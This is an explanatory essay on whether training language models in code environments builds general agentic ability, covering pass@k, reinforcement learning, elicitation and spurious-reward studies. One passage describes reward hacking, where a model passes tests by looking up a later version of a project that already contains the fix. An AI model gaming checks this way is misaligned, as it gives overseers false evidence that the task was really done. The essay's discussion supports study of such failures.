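# Code environments and general agentic ability in language models: what counts as evidence of generalisation

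## The claim, its premises and the terms needed to judge it

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce new text. In the past few years, developers have also given these models access to a computer, so they can run commands, edit files and execute programs before answering. Developers first used this setup for programming. Several research groups now report that it also helps with other work, and that models trained this way improve at mathematics, reading long documents and following detailed instructions. Some of these groups describe the result as a gain in general ability.

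*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to write three sentences about medieval history, all with the same number of characters and no two sharing a word. This is very hard to do by writing the sentences directly. The model had a computer, so it wrote a short Python program to count the characters and list repeated words. Its first draft failed the check, so it used a program to generate and filter candidates until some passed.

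This success shows at least that a model with a computer can meet a requirement that a program can check. A single case cannot settle whether the model is good at following instructions, or whether practice in programming makes a model better at tasks where nobody asked for a program. Although the task's subject is history, the difficult part is counting and searching, which is ordinary programming. The case also does not show where the model's skill came from or how often the same model would fail.

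### Models, agents and code environments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Post-training then refines the resulting base model for particular uses. Most of the dispute about code environments concerns post-training.

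An agent is a language model that acts in a loop: it issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. To repair a faulty program, an agent might list the files, open one, change a line, run the program, read the error message and change the line again. The model produces only text. Separate software, called the harness (Bengio and colleagues call it scaffolding), passes that text to the computer as a command and returns the output. The harness also determines which tools the model has, what standing instructions it receives and when the loop ends. An agent's score therefore measures the harness and the model together, as the AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. If a developer changes both at once, you can't tell from a better score which of them improved.

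The code environment is the computer on which the model runs commands. It is usually a container, an isolated system in which those commands cannot damage the host machine. Cheng and colleagues use a plain Linux container with Python and some scientific software. The model has one tool for running commands, one for editing files and one for declaring the task finished. With the command tool alone, it can install other software or build new tools. In sandbox mode, the model answers over many turns with access to such an environment; in text-only mode, it answers directly in text.

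This openness is the main reason to expect code environments to matter outside programming. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) contrasts a coding agent with a simple banking agent, which can use only the four tools its designers gave it: read the balance, withdraw, deposit and transfer. A coding agent writes, runs and debugs its own scripts as the work requires, so in theory it could enter any software environment, explore it and build whatever is missing. This argument concerns what the tools permit, so experiments are still needed to show whether models use them well in work unlike programming.

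### Scores and training methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, evaluators often run each task several times. Pass@1 is the chance of solving a task in one attempt, and pass@k is the chance of solving it in at least one of k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A task that a model solves one time in five has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@5 of about 67%. A rise in pass@1 can mean that the model now solves problems it could not solve before, or only that it has become more reliable on problems it could already solve within a few tries. Differences between scores are in percentage points (pp), so a move from 40% to 50% is a gain of 10 pp, or 25% in relative terms.

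Two post-training methods recur in the experiments. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers or, for an agent, example sequences of actions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL), the model makes its own attempts, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, set out a common version of RL for agents. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives an advantage:

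advantage = (score of the attempt − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of ten attempts pass and score 1, while the other eight score 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success has an advantage of +2 and each failure has one of −0.5. The procedure adjusts the weights to make the actions in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the other eight less likely. It does this for every action in an attempt, including useless steps in a successful attempt and sensible steps in a failed one.

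If all ten attempts pass, or all fail, the group contains no difference to learn from. In *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain report the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and at firms that build training environments. Several wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. RL of this kind needs the model to succeed occasionally already, whereas SFT can use even a single good example from any source.

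### Why developers train agents on code

RL needs a very large number of scored attempts, and attempts at coding tasks are easy to score. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) explains that a computer can verify code by running it against unit tests, short programs that check whether the code does what it should. *CodeMidas* (2026) shows the usual parts of a training task. The model receives a written statement of what to build and a container that holds the existing code. The tests are added to the container only after the model has finished working, and they return a pass or a fail.

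Developers want automatic checks because no team of human graders could keep up with the scale of current training. In a single training step described in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts, each 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anthropic notes that market surveys and scientific reports are also inherently harder to judge, because experts may disagree about whether such a document is complete.

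Mathematical answers are also easy to check, but most mathematical problems need no environment. Programming offers long tasks that people have actually had to do. Public software projects keep records of reported faults and the changes that fixed them. *GLM-5* (2026) describes using such records to build more than 10,000 checkable environments from thousands of projects in nine programming languages. To fix a fault in a large project, an agent has to find the relevant files, guess the cause, test that guess and recover from mistakes. Those habits would also be useful in an office or a laboratory if they carried over.

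Solutions that pass the same tests can differ greatly in how well they are engineered. A model may also pass without solving the problem itself, for instance by looking up a later version of the project that already contains the fix. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment.

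Whether the skill carries over matters because developers train agents on a narrow range of tasks and people then use them on a far wider one. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with US occupations. The overwhelming majority of the tasks are computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of employment. Management work is 88% digital but supplies 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work is 70% digital but supplies 0.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, since benchmark builders favour fields with clear instructions and easily checked results. They counted benchmark tasks and not the laboratories' private training data, so their results are only indirect evidence of what developers train on.

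Developers could close the gap by building environments for other kinds of work, and they have begun to, but it is expensive. Barber and Denain were told that a single task typically costs $200 to $2,000, and that a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. Some companies' work is private, so outsiders cannot copy it. If training on code raised ability at every kind of work, much of this building would be unnecessary.

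### The argument in six premises

*MiMo-V2.6* contains a typical statement of the claim. After RL, the model scored higher on tests of coding, general workflows, visual tasks and cybersecurity, and its developers interpreted these gains as "more general agentic intelligence". How much more evidence does that interpretation need?

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) offers a way to judge whether benchmark results support a broader conclusion. It draws on the theory of psychological testing, where a score on a set of puzzles has to support a conclusion about something wider, such as intelligence. The paper writes this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with additional assumptions A. Broader inferences require more assumptions. One failed step may be enough to undermine the conclusion, even if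 the others hold.

For the claim that training in code environments raises general ability, the assumptions come to six:

1. The tests lie outside the training domain, the range of tasks, subjects and interfaces that the training covered.
2. The answers are not remembered or looked up.
3. The scores measure the ability they are named after.
4. The training caused the gain.
5. The gain exceeds what chance would produce.
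6. The tests together represent general ability.

The first premise bears on *MiMo-V2.6*, whose training environments covered the same four areas as its tests: coding, general, visual and cybersecurity tasks. Improvement in these areas is a real achievement, but it is a different finding from improvement in an area outside training. Liu and colleagues distinguish in-domain from cross-domain generalisation. In-domain generalisation means handling new tasks of a familiar sort, as when an agent trained to shop on one website shops on another. In cross-domain generalisation, the tools, situations or goals differ substantially, as between shopping and mathematics. Liu and colleagues judge that much of the reported evidence that RL generalises is in-domain.

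A test can also differ from the training tasks and still not measure what its users think it measures. The model may have seen the problem and its answer during pre-training, or it may be able to search for the answer during the test if the environment has internet access. Even if the model solves the problem without recalling or looking up the answer, its success may be credited to the wrong ability. For example, if every task in a test of instruction following has a rule that a program can check, as the medieval sentences did, a model could raise its score just by getting better at writing such programs.

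The fourth premise is that the code environment caused the difference between scores before and after training. A later version of a model often differs from an earlier one in several ways. It may have had more training of every kind, run in a newer harness or write longer answers. An experimenter therefore needs a second model with the same history except for the code environment. The fifth premise is that the difference is large enough to trust. On a test with 30 problems, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

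The remaining step is to infer general ability from results on particular tests. Scores on six tests might all rise for one narrow reason, such as a short calculation helping with each. The tests might also leave out most of what people mean by general ability, such as negotiating with a colleague or judging which of two plans is wiser.

These distinctions are standard in experimental design. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which addresses trials that give some people AI assistance and withhold it from others, separates four kinds of validity. Construct validity concerns whether a study measures what it is supposed to measure (premise 3), and internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the difference (premise 4). Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether there is an effect and how large it is (premise 5), and external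 validity concerns how far the finding extends (premises 1 and 6). Premise 2 corresponds to Freiesleben and Zezulka's requirement that the test data be independent of the model.

The first five premises must all hold for the same test. One experiment might use a test far from the training domain whose answers are widely available online, and another might use a newly written test that closely resembles the training tasks. Even together, the two experiments include no test that is both far from the training domain and free of published answers. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a similar fault in a case from legal research, where a benchmark and a study of the system in use may each be sound but not combine into one argument.

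If a premise fails, a narrower version of the claim usually still holds. If only the sixth fails, the training still improved performance on the particular tests. If the fourth fails, the model still improved, but the cause is unknown. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this narrowing as a normal part of the method. On their account, scores on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, are a poor guide to a model's error rate on other images but a fairly good guide to which of two models is better.

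A claim about giving a model a computer needs fewer premises than a claim about training it in one. The experimenter compares the same model's answers in sandbox mode and text-only mode. Premise 1 does not apply because the weights stay the same, so there is no new training whose domain the tests must lie outside. Premise 4 is easier to satisfy because the question is only whether the computer made the difference, although the instructions and the amount of text the model may produce usually change too. The other premises still apply, and the ban on looking up answers is harder to enforce once the computer has a network connection. The experiment also supports a narrower conclusion, that the model can do more with a computer than without one, which leaves open whether it has learned anything.

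## Elicitation: bringing out what a model can already do

A model can score higher on a test without having learned anything, for example because its users gave it a better tool or worded the question more clearly. Researchers call this elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the model already has. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with teaching, in which training adds something new to the weights. Scores alone cannot distinguish the two, because a model with a dormant ability and a model without it may start at the same score, and both may improve with training.

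If training in a code environment mainly brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training, the gains will stop once the model uses those abilities fully, but if it teaches the model something new, more training should keep helping.

Elicitation can come from new tools, a better prompt, or training that makes a model do reliably what it previously did only occasionally. Tools and prompts leave the weights unchanged, so any ability that appears was already in the model or comes from the tool. Training can elicit existing abilities, teach new ones, or do both, and researchers have debated since 2025 which of these RL does.

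### Seven models with and without a computer

Cheng and colleagues tested how access to a computer affects a model's scores without training the model to use it. Their January 2026 paper, since retitled, covers seven models and six subjects outside programming. Every model worked in a copy of the same container, with the three tools described earlier, internet access and up to 100 turns. The table gives the sandbox score minus the text-only score, in percentage points.

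| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
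| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

The six stronger models improved in 32 of 36 comparisons and did worse in 4. Their average gain was 8.2 pp in mathematics, 5.3 in instruction following, 5.1 in physics, 4.3 in chemistry and 2.0 on long documents, with a loss of 0.4 pp in biomedicine. Most of the benefit therefore came on tasks where a program can do part of the work. Qwen3-Coder rose from 26.0% to 41.5% in mathematics, and DeepSeek gained 14.4 pp in instruction following, where a program can check the output against the instructions. On the biomedical questions, which depend more on specialist knowledge, GPT-5 lost 6.8 pp and Kimi lost 5.0. Even a suitable task does not guarantee a gain, since MiniMax lost 11.7 pp in instruction following.

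Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong agentic models benefit consistently from the sandbox while weaker ones struggle. For part of their analysis, they define a strong model as one that scores higher in sandbox mode than in text-only mode, which makes the conclusion partly true by definition. Their only weak model is Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model. It scored higher than Qwen3-Coder in text-only mathematics (46.0% against 26.0%) and chemistry, but the sandbox lowered its scores in both subjects while raising Qwen3-Coder's. Since Qwen3-Coder specialises in code, practice with tools may predict the gain better than general ability, though two models are too few to establish this.

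The models' commands fit this explanation. Cheng and colleagues searched them for signs of fetching outside resources, handling files, and computation such as numerical solvers or long loops. The stronger models averaged 12.6 turns per task, fetching resources in 6.2% of their turns, handling files in 21.1% and computing in 12.5%. Qwen3-4B averaged 23.7 turns, nearly twice as many, but fetched resources in only 0.8% of them, handled files in 2.9% and computed in 2.9%.

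Use also varied by subject. The stronger models ran computations in 43.4% of their turns in mathematics and fetched outside resources in 18.4% of their turns in chemistry. They took the fewest turns in biomedicine, 6.5 on average. These counts come from matching patterns in the commands, so they measure what the models did but not whether it helped.

### Tools, instructions and extra text

Sandbox mode changes the model's standing instructions as well as its tools. The instructions describe the model as an expert in solving problems with code and require it to write code to a file and run it. They forbid it to "just think about the answer" or to write programs that simply state an answer such as "A". On a multiple-choice medical question there may be nothing to compute, so some of the losses in biomedicine could come from these instructions rather than from access to the computer.

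Models often do better when they write more, so longer output might explain some of the gains. Qwen3-Coder used about 2,500 tokens per mathematics problem in text-only mode and 10,400 in the sandbox, counting the output of its programs. But Kimi and MiniMax scored higher in the sandbox while using fewer tokens, so extra text cannot explain their gains. Kimi went from 25,700 tokens to 14,900, and MiniMax from 22,400 to 20,900.

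The effect of the instructions is harder to rule out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) made eight small models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", although the models had no way to run Python. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4% to 64.4% and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.2% to 60.4%, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. The added sentence alone changed some scores as much as the whole sandbox did in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

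Other prompts have had similar effects on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that a single worked example in the prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%, and its average over six mathematics tests from 22.4% to 37.4%. The web article *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes a gain of 19.4 pp from a prompt unrelated to the question. A score that changes this much with the prompt is a poor baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu therefore ask that any claimed improvement in reasoning from RL at least exceed the gain from putting a few worked examples in the prompt.

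The same standard would suit experiments with tools. An experimenter could add a third condition, in which the model receives the sandbox instructions but cannot run anything, and could give text-only mode the best prompt available. The models in the prompting experiments are older and much smaller than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newer models may react less to wording. Without the third condition, Cheng and colleagues' results show that the tools and instructions together usually help, but not how much of the improvement comes from the computer itself.

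### The difference as a measure of agentic potential

Cheng and colleagues propose to turn their comparison into a benchmark:

Δ = score in sandbox mode − score in text-only mode

One proposal is that Δ shows how effectively a model can use a computer, and so reveals an "agentic potential" that its text-only score does not measure. This has some appeal because each model serves as its own baseline. A model that knows a lot of mathematics but cannot operate a computer would have a high text-only score and a low Δ.

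But the text-only score limits how large Δ can be. GPT-5 scored 87.8% in mathematics without the sandbox, so it could gain at most 12.2 pp. It gained 10.1 pp, which removed 83% of its errors. Qwen3-Coder could have gained 74.0 pp and gained 15.5 pp, which removed 21% of its errors. Qwen3-Coder therefore has the largest Δ of the seven models in mathematics, although GPT-5 removed the largest share of its errors. As text-only scores approach 100%, Δ must shrink towards zero even for a model that uses the sandbox perfectly.

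Δ can also fall when a model gets better. After Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder in the sandbox, its mathematics scores rose in both modes, but the text-only score rose more, so Δ dropped from 15.5 to 12.9 pp. A developer could also raise Δ by making the model worse at answering in text.

Δ also depends on the computer and instructions the model is given. In one chemistry task, a model had to predict the properties of molecules from the names of compounds. It installed Java, then downloaded and ran OPSIN, a program that converts chemical names into structures. The model found the right program and got it working, but OPSIN did the chemical conversion. The same model in a container without a network connection would have had a different Δ. The measure is informative only alongside the two scores it is calculated from.

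### Counting the problems a model can solve

Once training has changed the weights, a higher score could come from teaching or from elicitation. Researchers usually try to separate them by comparing pass@k at large values of k. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts (pass@64) is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. If RL then raises the chance per attempt to 60%, pass@1 grows twelvefold, but pass@64 rises only from about 96% to nearly 100%, because the model could already solve the problem.

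Nobody knows the true chance per attempt, so it has to come from a sample. The evaluator draws n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Take ten attempts with two successes, and k = 5. There are 252 groups of five, of which 56 contain no success, so the estimate is 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 67%. Over many repetitions that shortcut comes out too low on average, while the estimator above comes out right.

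When k equals n, the estimator records only whether any attempt succeeded. This matters at the right-hand end of a pass@k curve, where researchers look for the limits of a model. Failing a problem 64 times in a row doesn't show that a model can't solve it, because the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 4.6%, at the usual 95% confidence.

### Whether RL adds ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. With one attempt, the RL-trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and overtook them. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and tested it on 821 other problems from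 the collection and on MATH-500. Scores are in per cent.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After RL, the share of Omni-MATH problems solved at the first attempt almost tripled, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by 5.2 pp. Yue and colleagues infer that RL makes a model find good answers in fewer attempts, within a range fixed by pre-training, and that it tends to narrow this range. Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, the original model solved 23 at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In part of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the model solved 23 problems before RL and 20 after, only one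 of which was new.

A model might reach a correct mathematical answer by luck if it makes enough attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 25 of the hardest problems, and for 24 of them it produced at least one sound line of reasoning. Luck is even less likely to explain success in programming, because a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests.

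They also showed that pass@k can increase when training expands what a model is able to solve. A model trained by SFT on the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, scored higher than the original model at every k. This training, known as distillation, brings in solutions from outside, whereas RL works with whatever the model itself produces.

The evidence that RL does not expand the range of problems a model can solve is stronger than the evidence that RL narrows it. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on the Omni-MATH test problems. Pass@256 was 69.1% before training and between 67.0% and 69.7% after. Pass@k declines with longer training, partly because RL makes a model's answers less varied. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of the trained model's output to match the original's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's.

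Their broadest claim, that all the reasoning of RL-trained models already exists in the original models, has less support. It draws on a test that measured, for two problems, how much probability the original model assigned to the trained model's answers.

### Longer training, new procedures and agents

One possible reply is that Yue and colleagues studied too little training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and on more varied tasks, and took steps to keep its answers diverse. The reported gains were 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These are large for a small model, but they are gains in ordinary scores, which Yue and colleagues never doubted that RL raises. Without a comparison at large k, the gain on logic puzzles could come from new methods or from reliable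 use of a method that had worked occasionally.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tests this more directly with invented families of programming problems. The starting model failed some of these even after many attempts (128, for example). RL with a pass-or-fail reward achieved nothing on them, since a group of attempts that all fail leaves the model nothing to learn from. The model learned to solve them when training first gave partial credit, which distinguishes failures that are closer to success, and later required full correctness. This counts against a fixed ceiling, since the obstacle lay at least partly in the reward.

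Other experiments test whether RL can combine skills that a model has learned separately. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models also solved games with more numbers than in training, and games whose solutions had a structure absent from training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that RL builds such combinations if the model has first learned the component skills, and otherwise only amplifies what the model can already do.

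*OMEGA* (2025) found that RL raised accuracy on one kind of geometry problem by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, but the gains on single skills did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two of them. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy.

In many cases, RL can succeed only if the base model already produces the desired answers often enough, according to a theoretical result by Foster and colleagues cited in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026). A base model is more likely to meet this condition when a task requires recombining skills it already has than when it requires inventing a new method.

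Yue and colleagues had suggested that agents might be different, because an agent gets new information from its environment at every turn. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a search tool. Their measure, pass@(k,T), is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, each with up to T rounds of searching. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, an agent must first search for the director and then use the name in a second search, so repeating the first search many times can't replace the second.

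Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on 200 questions and then gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds per attempt. Of 100 questions that needed searches in sequence, the untrained model solved 77 at least once and the RL-trained model solved 81, gaining five questions and losing one. The gap widened as the number of attempts grew, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. A third model, trained by SFT on expert solutions to the same 200 questions, solved 73. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL enlarged what the agent could do.

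A net gain of four questions is weak evidence for that. On the control, 100 mathematics problems without a search tool, the RL-trained model gained three and lost three, so six answers can change even where training made no overall difference. If each of the six changed search questions had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time.

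The advantage over SFT is more convincing. The RL-trained model solved nine questions that the SFT model missed, and missed one that the SFT model solved. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also found that RL had shifted the agent towards strategies it already used, and had mostly improved how it used the information it retrieved. So even where the set of solved questions grew, the agent seems to have made better use of strategies it already had.

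Most of these experiments apply modest amounts of RL to models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. They therefore don't establish a limit on what RL can do at the scale of the leading laboratories.

### Random and wrong rewards

If RL mostly brings out existing abilities, the reward may not need to carry much information. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with increasingly poor rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 pp, rewarding particular wrong answers 24.1, rewarding answers at random (with a 50% chance each) 21.4, and rewarding any answer in the requested format 13.8. RL on a single problem with its correct answer added 26.0, about as much as the single worked example in the prompt, even though one problem can teach very little mathematics.

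Shao and colleagues traced much of this to the model's behaviour before training. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and, since it could not run the code, predicted the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code.

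Further experiments support a causal link. Rewarding answers just for containing the word "python" also raised the scores of the Qwen2.5-Math models. When Shao and colleagues rewarded the right format only in answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping. Rewards for correct answers still helped under the same restriction, so they do more than encourage the models to write code.

Random rewards favour one habit, even though they should push a model in no particular direction. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a safeguard in the RL algorithm that cancels an update once a token's probability has moved too far from its previous value. If the limit is 20% either way, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72 and an upper limit of 1.08. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, clipping can stop this token's fall but never its rise. A token with a probability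 of 0.01 can reach both of its limits, 0.008 and 0.012. Random pushes up and down therefore do not cancel out for common tokens, and habits that were already frequent become more so. With clipping switched off, they no longer saw a consistent rise, and the results varied by chance from run to run.

The effect depends heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing or got worse with random or wrong rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the knowledge cutoffs of all the models in the study, rewards not based on correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 percentage points, and rewards based on correct answers did clearly better. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability, and advise testing RL methods on several model families.

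Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that Qwen2.5's pre-training data included the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) gives the same explanation and describes layers of the model through which spurious rewards activate memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the gains mainly to changes in entropy, the variety in a model's output. Clipped random updates change entropy without adding any information about the task.

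Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, which contamination alone cannot explain. They used OLMo-2, whose developers have published copies saved at many points in its training. Early copies hardly improved even when the reward was correct. Later ones improved with correct rewards only. Some copies saved after the developers began adding selected, task-focused data also improved a great deal with random rewards.

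Mao and colleagues trained two successive copies of a model on the same answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later copy gained 4.5 percentage points on average and the earlier copy gained 0.6. With another set, the later copy gained 13.7 and the earlier copy 2.9. How much a model gains from training thus depends on its earlier training.

The averages are a better guide to the effect of the random reward than the larger reported gains, such as a rise from 13.5% to 80.0%, which come from the best of 16 runs. Choosing the best run by its test score uses information about correct answers that the random reward had left out.

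### Telling a new ability from readier use of an old one

Mao and colleagues also found two copies of OLMo-2 that solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. After the same training on correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%. They use "reachability" to mean the level a model can attain with a given kind and amount of training. On this view, eliciting and teaching differ in degree, because a model can attain more with a larger training budget. The useful question is how much new information the training had to supply.

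Donoway and colleagues propose to measure that in bits. The trainer goes through the examples in order and records how badly the model predicts each answer just before learning from it. From each of these values the trainer subtracts the average error that remains at the end of training, measured on fresh examples, and then adds up the differences:

excess description length = Σ (loss on example i before learning from it − final test loss)

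Suppose two models are trained on 1,000 questions with four possible answers each. Both start by guessing, which gives a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.1 bits. A model that gets there after ten examples has absorbed about 10 × 1.9 = 19 bits, while one that needs 800 examples has absorbed about 1,520. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first had the ability nearly ready and the second had to learn it. The measure requires a target answer for every example, so it suits SFT better than RL, where the model generates its own attempts.

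Researchers have to combine indirect checks to tell whether RL taught a model something new or elicited what it could already do. Training with random rewards shows how much of a gain occurs without information about correct answers, and a well-chosen prompt shows how much occurs without RL. Sampling many answers per problem from the models before and after RL (pass@k at large k) shows whether the original model could already solve the problems. If these checks don't explain the gain, and it extends to new problems that need the same procedure, teaching is a more likely explanation than elicitation.

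Long tasks in a code environment make the last comparison harder to interpret. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the model gets each step right 80% of the time, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of finishing is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the reliability of each step to 98%, the chance of finishing becomes 36%. Judged by pass@256, the model would seem to have acquired a new ability, although it could already perform every step before training. A tester would have to examine the steps separately to see that only their reliability had changed.

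The same arithmetic shows why elicitation can be very useful in practice. For someone who needs the whole task done, raising the success rate from 1 in 70,000 to better than 1 in 3 matters more than whether any step was new. That question still affects what one may expect elsewhere. More reliable use of a habit such as checking one's work could help in many subjects, while more reliable use of Python will help mainly where Python is useful. After Cheng and colleagues trained models in the sandbox, self-checking phrases became more common even in the models' text-only answers. The models already wrote such phrases before training, which suggests they were using an old habit more readily, but without scores at large k, a new ability remains possible.

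## Training domain: when a test lies outside it

A claim of general ability needs the gain to appear outside the training domain, whether training adds an ability or only makes an existing one more reliable. Researchers use "outside" for very different tests. An agent trained to buy shirts on a simulated shopping site might be tested on buying shoes there, answering questions with a search engine or solving a mathematics problem. The table orders the possible changes roughly by distance from the training domain, starting with the nearest.

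| What is new in the test | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Easy requests in a simulated shop | Hard requests in the same shop |
| Benchmark, in the same format | Finding functions in a software project | Repairing faults in a software project |
| Harness | File and office tasks in one harness | Similar tasks in another harness |
| Length | Tasks of ten steps | Tasks of a hundred steps |
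| Tools and states | Answering questions with a search engine | Buying products on a shopping site |
| Subject | Shopping | Mathematics |

The order reflects how much of the training situation remains in the test. It does not predict how far scores will fall.

### From new tasks to new harnesses

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the case closest to the training domain. They used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches and clicks until it finds a product that fits a request. They sorted the requests by how well an untrained model did on them, then trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on only the easy ones. Its score on the hard requests rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Easy and hard requests shared the same pages and commands, so the agent could learn how the shop works from the easy ones.

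In *HYBRID-GYM*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to new benchmarks in the same format as the training tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by SFT on four artificial programming tasks, including one in which the agent finds the function that matches a description and writes a comment in it. The model gained 25.4 pp on SWE-bench Verified (real faults reported in public software projects), 7.9 pp on a benchmark of writing tests and 5.1 pp on one of writing software libraries. None of these three kinds of task appeared in training, but Xie and colleagues had designed the training tasks to end, like the test tasks, with an edit to the project's files. A variant in which the agent only wrote a plan did not transfer well, so some of the gain depended on the shared format.

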